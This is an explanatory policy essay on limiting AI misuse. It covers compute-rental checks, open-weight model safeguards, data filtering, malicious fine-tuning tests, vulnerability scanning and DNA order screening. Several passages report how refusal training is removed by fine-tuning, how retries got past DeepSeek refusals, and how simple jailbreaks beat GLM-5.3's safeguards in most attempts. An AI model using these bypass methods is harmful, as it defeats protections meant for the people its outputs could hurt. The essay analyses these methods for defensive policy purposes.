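US policymakers have shifted their attention from hackers to China. Export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent those chips in another country. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, it would depend on companies being willing to report high-paying customers.

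The Commerce Department went further on 16 November 2026 with a rule to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is interim, so its details may change (Political Wire, *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Companies can hardly obey it without knowing who their customers are, so it may bring in some of the checks that the 2024 proposal did not.

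Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers. Exported chips can't be recalled, but a cloud provider can monitor how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time. They feared that a ban would end this monitoring and push China to build its own supply. Their argument is weaker when the provider isn't honest and cooperative. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies access to American chips.

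### Ways around a threshold

When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their deposits into smaller ones. A developer could similarly divide a $50 million computing project equally among ten cloud companies, and would then reach only 10 per cent of the threshold at each, well short of the first warning.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place. Providers could also compare customer lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest, but American competition law may limit what they can share, and Egan and Heim ask the government to clarify this.

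Comparing names doesn't help if each order comes from a different shell company, a firm that exists mainly to hide its owner. Investigators can look into the owners of a few dozen very large customers, and Egan and Heim suggest government spot checks, but investigators could not do this for millions of small customers. Resellers also make checks harder, because a cloud company may verify a reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the reseller's customers.

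Customers can also avoid American checks by renting from a foreign provider. In 2024, three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, so US rules can cover most of that market, but Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were competing with them in some countries. If only American providers ask intrusive questions, honest customers who value privacy also have a reason to leave. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that don't adopt similar checks, though Egan and Heim would try persuasion first.

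No version of the threshold would catch misuse that needs little computing, as Egan and Heim accept. The researchers who generated 40,000 potential toxins on an old MacBook would have been far below it, as would a criminal who rents one server to control ransomware. Egan and Heim suggest that a brief identity check on every cloud customer could supplement the full checks on the largest. This would give the police a name to investigate, though PurpleUrchin's use of fake and stolen cards suggests that the name would often be false. It would also extend the burden of identity checks to millions of ordinary users.

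## Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone who wants to misuse the model needs only enough computing to run it, not to train one. That amount is far below any threshold for checking cloud customers. Request filters, account bans and identity checks don't stop the misuse either, because they run on computers that the provider controls.

The only safeguard that comes with a model's downloaded weights is its training to refuse harmful requests. Whoever downloads them can usually undo that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their choice.

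People who want to misuse an open-weight model often don't need to remove its safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by trying again a few times (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

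A release is also permanent. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a cluster of expensive chips. But smaller models catch up quickly. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

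### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals fairly easily, but adding knowledge the model never learned is harder. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

The researchers first had an existing model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. They kept every training document with fewer than two of those terms, which was over 90 per cent of them, without further checks. They then used a small classifier to choose which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

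The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that show whether a model knows the field. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

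The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost around $100 to rent. This is a good result for the defence, but a determined attacker could afford to train for much longer.

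An attacker can also supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find such a passage could read it without the model's help. That is partly right, but a beginner may find ten papers and still need a model to explain how they fit together.

Filtering can make a model less useful to honest users, and the tests don't fully measure this loss. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their checks on general ability because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. A virologist who downloads a filtered model would probably find it worse at her work, and she can't apply for an exemption as she could with a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could filter the training data and give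 trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge.

The models in the experiment had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking skills, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company offered the model through its own apps and API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3.

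The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It also prevented little marginal risk, because attackers could use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, less than five percentage points below the stronger version.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology because much of it is ordinary programming skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do long software jobs and find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, up from 24.4 per cent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The gain was larger than the company had aimed for. A developer can remove hacking manuals from the training data, but it has to keep the programming material if it wants a good programming model.

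### Training that survives modification

Some developers try to make the safeguards in a finished model hard to remove. One of the best methods O'Brien and colleagues found in earlier research was circuit breaking, which acts on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The developer trains the model further to keep these numbers the same for harmless text but scramble them for harmful text, so that it can't use the knowledge it contains. In a related method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs these numbers to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

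Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Filtering still worked after the same training. Circuit breaking probably failed because fine-tuning a model to suppress an ability usually hides the ability without erasing it, so a little more training can bring it back.

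Filtering and circuit breaking work better together. Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using dangerous passages that an attacker supplied, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passages. The researchers also found no convincing evidence that teaching models false information about biological threats improved on filtering.

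These results date from 2025, but little had changed by July 2026, when AISI wrote that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights and that no current approach guarantees safety.

### Testing the worst version first

OpenAI assumed that people would modify gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, and tried to find out how dangerous those changes could make the models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code.

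In OpenAI's tests, the modified versions did not reach "High", the level of danger at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Both performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below that level. OpenAI also examined whether the release would help people with biology much more than other open-weight models already did. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests.

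This is more informative than testing a model with its refusals intact, since attackers will remove them. OpenAI also had better training tools than most attackers, which made its test demanding. But it could test only the methods available in 2025, and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights for years. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model.

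Comparing the model with other open-weight models also has the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds only a little risk but the increases can add up. And if a test shows that the modified version is dangerous, the developer still has to choose between filtering the training data, offering the model only as a hosted service, and accepting the risk.

### Delays, licences and hosting sites

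A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing the weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

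Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could still have an effect once people ran the weights themselves, and it proved weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what SaferAI found for GLM-5.2.

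Even a short delay between offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights lets outsiders test it while the developer can still decide not to publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking skills in between. But eleven days is very little time to repair the software flaws a model can find, and a developer that has already announced a release date will find it awkward to cancel.

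Developers can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, the legal terms for using it. Stable Diffusion's first public licence, issued in 2022, banned uses such as exploiting children. But a licence won't deter a criminal who is willing to commit fraud or extortion. The terms mainly affect companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which are less likely to misuse a model.

A licence can still help by giving the developer grounds to sue a business that openly sells a harmful service, such as an app for making sexual deepfakes. It does little against an anonymous offender or one in a country whose courts won't enforce it. Many developers don't use their licences to restrict harmful uses. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 and a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but Moonshot published K3 under a more restrictive licence.

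Restrictions on use also conflict with the accepted meaning of "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten conditions of the standard definition, including that a licence must not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. A licence that forbids weapons research therefore isn't open source, even if anyone can download the model.

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can remove a model or make people apply for it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, took their attack material from a collection that researchers had to register for. In 2022 Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. People who already had copies could still keep and share them.

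Removing models works better when offenders depend on easy access. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. People with the skill to build such a model can still do so, but others have lost a convenient place to find one, which should stop some of them from making sexual deepfakes.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can screen requests, as Anthropic does. This could matter for models as large as K3, which few people can run at home. But an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen, or rent chips and run the model himself. Screening will therefore stop mostly casual misuse, unless nearly all of these companies do it.

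### How long closed models stay ahead

If an open-weight model can soon do whatever a closed model can, restricting the closed model only delays misuse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

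The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index of hacking ability that Lee and Barry (2026) used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

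Other researchers have compared different models and tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the gap since January in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated a single model on general ability and hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

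| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
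| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the difference comes from the date on which researchers measure the gap. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, which is why Raschka has two figures for the same model. Lee and Barry counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. Counting back from the release would have given a gap of about five months.

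They also published before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap in hacking ability may have narrowed since. But a sudden advance in closed models widens the gap. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. By October, GLM-5.3 had still not matched Mythos Preview's score.

How far open-weight models appear to lag also depends on the test. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so those tests probably make open-weight models look closer than they are. Hacking scores depend heavily on which part of hacking a test covers. In Z.ai's own testing, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 per cent, but scored far lower at writing exploits, with 54.4 per cent against 78.0. Lee and Barry's index consists mostly of exploit-writing tests, and some models' scores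 on it rest on only a few tests.

Open-weight models are sometimes further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, though CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, but it could not take full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain K3's weakness. If so, closed models' refusals to write exploits could be slowing the spread of hacking skills by leaving fewer examples to train other models on.

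These figures exclude models that companies keep to themselves, so they measure how far open-weight models are behind the models the public can use. That is usually the relevant gap for a restriction on a closed model. If a filter stopped every attacker from using a new closed model, and an equally capable open-weight model followed three months later, the filter would prevent at most three months of the harm the new model would have added, plus any later harm that defenders used those months to prevent.

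Delaying the release of a model's weights can give defenders valuable time. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A few months would help much less against a new virus. Delay is therefore a reasonable policy for hacking tools, but models that could help make a pandemic virus need a lasting safeguard, such as filtering, or their weights should not be published at all.

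### The dispute over publishing weights

Supporters of openness argue, with good evidence, that outsiders can examine a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights. AISI's researchers need weights for some of their safety work, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Opponents can accept this and still object that finding a fault in an open-weight model doesn't repair the copies already in use. A developer could instead give the weights only to selected researchers, although the leak of LLaMA shows how easily such an arrangement fails.

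Openness also increases competition. AISI estimated that a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help small companies' security teams and criminals alike. Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. He may be right, but government tests are better evidence than a competitor's warning.

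Downloadable models also give users privacy and independence. A hospital that runs its own model keeps its patients' records to itself, and no provider can withdraw the model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who identify cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Opponents have no full answer to this argument because, although the same privacy hides attackers, a provider that could monitor them could also monitor the hospital.

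Most of the disagreement is about marginal risk. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of much change. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had predicted in April "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

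A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then became public in October, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument. He largely stood by it but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works, though he still thought people would cope.

Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is conclusive. A major attack can take more than a month to plan and carry out, and victims may not discover a break-in until much later. The October vulnerabilities don't show that open-weight models were responsible, since researchers and attackers can also find flaws with closed models.

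Controlled tests give clearer evidence that the risk has grown. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. One of these exploits could let an attacker take files from a person's computer if that person just visited a web page. An attacker must still set up the page and get people to visit it, as Lambert points out, but criminals already know how to do that, and making the exploit used to be the harder part.

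Opponents also argue that releasing weights can't be undone, while models keep getting more capable. This is a good reason to be more careful about releasing weights than about offering hosted access. But most models have no ability that could cause a catastrophe, and withholding them has drawbacks too, so the argument doesn't justify withholding every model.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that advises the president on technology policy, considered these arguments in a report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the US government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

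Since then, the capabilities of models have changed more than the gap between open and closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in the same month as the NTIA report, was 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. In 2024, a model two months behind the best could not write working exploits for a modern browser on its own. The NTIA's finding was reasonable for the models it examined but is no longer a good guide to the strongest ones.

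The government now does some of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended, through CAISI's tests, but it has not restricted open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, while the EU's AI Act exempts some open models from part of its rules. An American ban would not have stopped Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing their weights in China.

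That is why some people think governments should stop trying to control access. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This argument is mostly convincing for hacking but much less so for biology, where O'Brien and colleagues have shown that developers can leave much of the dangerous knowledge out of a model.

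## Protecting the targets of attacks

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but a criminal who uses it still needs a target, and an exploit fails if someone has already repaired the flaw it relies on. Protecting targets acts at the harm stage of the Misuse Chain and works whichever model the criminal used. It doesn't require anyone to identify the criminal, read their requests or restrict other people's access.

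### Spam

Email is an old and successful example. Anyone can write to anyone without permission, and spammers have exploited this for decades. Email providers responded mainly by filtering incoming mail. A mail server checks a message's source, its content and how other recipients have treated similar messages. It then delivers the message, moves it to a spam folder or rejects it.

In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), cited by Anderljung and Hazell, Rao and Reiley estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. This implies that these defences stop 299 of every 300 spam messages that people would otherwise see. The exact number is uncertain because nobody has observed a world without spam filters, but email would clearly be much less useful without them.

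A spam filter's mistakes usually do little harm, because the recipient can still find a misfiled message in the spam folder. The filter can therefore have a false positive rate that would be unacceptable in a system that closes accounts.

Spam still costs its targets money despite filtering. Email stayed open, but its honest users paid for the defence. Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue.

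### Results without access to the model

Software companies can use a powerful model defensively without being able to direct it. Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for business customers, searches their code for flaws. Since 21 August 2026 it has been able to use Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted users. The customer selects code, and the tool returns a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested repair. A person must approve every repair.

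The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos 5, so they can't try a jailbreak or ask for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. A tool for repairing flaws in code, for example, might return only a list of suggested patches.

Some risk remains, because an attacker can also use the description of a flaw to exploit it. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code that the customer owns, but a dishonest customer might copy an open-source program that other people rely on and scan it. The customer would still have to write the exploit alone or with another model, which is harder than asking Mythos 5 but easier than it used to be.

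Honest customers lose some useful help too. A defender can't ask Mythos 5 to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, which would help her decide what to repair first. She also can't ask it whether an attacker could combine two minor flaws into a serious one. To work through a repair with an AI model, she has to use one her organisation already has. A hospital that buys its software usually can't scan or repair the code, so it depends on the supplier.

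### Help for open-source projects

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans important projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Projects that join get the model's reports immediately, without human review.

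Having maintainers check the reports removes a delay at Anthropic. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and says the service is for those that can keep up. The projects with the fewest people, which may need the most help, are therefore the least able to use it.

Checking vulnerability reports can take a lot of work even for a well-run project. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic claimed that 94.2 per cent of its findings were real. One project's results can't disprove an average, especially when its code has been examined as closely as curl's, but the gap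 is large enough to justify an independent check.

Anthropic also created the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Its grants are meant to pay for repairs to widely used projects, for ways of automating scans and repairs that other projects can copy, and for designs that resist whole classes of attack. The grants come as credits for using Claude, which can cover scans and draft patches but not the time volunteers spend reviewing those patches. Review matters because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News noted, citing work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode.

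### Many flaws, fewer repairs

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. The figures came from a survey of only some Glasswing partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

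Outsiders can't easily check such totals. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws in an earlier Glasswing report had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Some secrecy is reasonable. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. But Anthropic could publish how many flaws its partners have patched without revealing where any of them are.

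Companies that control their own code can fix flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model.

Progress was much slower in open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the 90-day period, and some patches probably went uncounted because maintainers didn't announce them. But several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

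Anthropic keeps a public ledger that appears to cover these open-source scans. VulnCheck, a security company, compared two versions of it.

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. According to figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), maintainers had fixed roughly 4 per cent of the 5,100 or so public findings that Anthropic had reported to them, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Many of those findings had been in the ledger for less than two months. The 217 fixes are about 0.6 per cent of all findings, but that share is unfairly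 low because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the flaws.

The 217 fixes also don't show how many of the 129,000 flaws remain. Partners found most of the 129,000 in their own software, and Mozilla made more fixes to one version of Firefox than the whole ledger records. The ledger probably misses some open-source fixes too, since VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

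Attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but successful defence would also keep the number low, because a flaw is of little use to attackers if defenders find and repair it first.

On 8 October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "but we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The project has clearly helped companies that have their own security staff, but there is much less evidence that it has made volunteer-run software safer. A long list of known but unrepaired flaws is also dangerous if somebody steals it.

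### The race to repair PHP

A patch protects a computer only once it reaches it. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, repaired two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in, and then steal data, change the site or leave a way back in.

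Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were ready. The attempt appeared in the records of MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy computers. Word of the flaws also leaked. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected warnings and temporary measures that administrators were sharing, such as blocking certain uploads. But one of PHP's core developers said that only updating PHP would solve the problem.

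The PHP team released the fixes on 21 October, at a time it had already announced. Some websites went offline until they could update, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks became widespread soon after the release. A public fix helps attackers because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox showed that an AI model can now do this cheaply, so defenders have less time to install a patch than when the work required an expert.

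Many server operators were not ready to install the fixes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. The fixes covered four recent series of PHP, but many servers ran outdated versions. Their owners might have to move to a newer series, which can break an old website.

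By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because the emergency updates may have prevented more. Investigators could learn more by comparing sites that updated within hours with similar sites that waited weeks.

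The PHP case also shows how restricting AI tools can hinder defenders. The researchers used AI models to find the flaws, so a filter that blocked every search for vulnerabilities could have left PHP's developers unaware of the flaws for longer, while at least one attacker apparently knew about them.

Organisations can also limit the damage from flaws they haven't patched. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help investigators find an intruder. Other checks can stop a crime after a break-in. In one case, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. The bank, a Glasswing partner, detected the fraud with the help of Mythos Preview and stopped the payment.

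### Checking orders for DNA

A design for a virus or toxin can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so defenders can also intervene at that stage. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies making chemicals to order should screen customers' requests and cooperate with the police. They think such measures probably matter even more than restrictions on the AI models that design toxins. Many companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders.

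A customer sends a DNA synthesis company the genetic sequence she wants. Software compares it with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert examines any close match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether she belongs to a real institution and has a legitimate reason for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more evidence or refuse.

Checks on DNA orders are better targeted than a filter on questions about biology. Students can read about viruses without ordering any DNA, and the company filling an order sees the actual sequence rather than a question that might have several purposes. A vaccine researcher may still have to explain her work and wait for an answer.

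Whether a company has to screen depends on where it is and who its customers are. The US government's 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Where screening is voluntary, a company that screens bears the cost and may lose customers to competitors that do not.

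Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that screening software missed many harmful proteins that had been redesigned with AI on a computer. After its makers improved it, the software caught most of them, but not all. Machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves create another gap unless manufacturers build in similar checks.

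Screening software is worth improving, but it helps only if suppliers use it. A legal duty to screen, checked with regular test orders, would therefore probably reduce the risk more than further improvements at the most careful companies.

### How much resilience can do

Some researchers want society to rely more on defences like these. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore want to reform institutions.

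The case for protecting targets is strong wherever several tools can do the same damage, because repairing a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it whichever tool they use, and even if they don't use AI.

Organisations that adapt slowly are a problem for defenders. A criminal can try a new model the day it comes out, while a village water company may need months to find the money and staff to replace an old control system. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the financial-services company Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Slow adaptation may delay many of AI's benefits without delaying the attacks.

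Resilience also shifts the burden from the people who supply a tool to the people it might harm. AI companies earn money from capable models, while curl's maintainers check bug reports and website owners install emergency updates. Anthropic's grants and free scans offset some of that burden, but the company decides how much to give. A fee on AI providers or public funding for important open-source projects would pay for the work more dependably.

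Some harms are too fast or too severe to absorb. Anderljung and Hazell think it would be hard to limit the damage from chemical weapons because an attacker could choose from so many targets. Deleting a sexual deepfake from a platform doesn't undo the harm if the victim's colleagues have already seen it. In a pandemic, early detection, cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective equipment would save lives, including when the disease is natural. But scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccines still took almost a year to reach the public. By then, the disease had killed well over a million people.

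## Laws that restrict tools, providers or offenders

A legal duty to screen DNA orders would apply to the companies that fill them. Other laws apply to people who sell a tool, host it for others or commit crimes with it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Lawmakers faced a similar choice with video recorders and hacking software.

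### Tools with lawful uses

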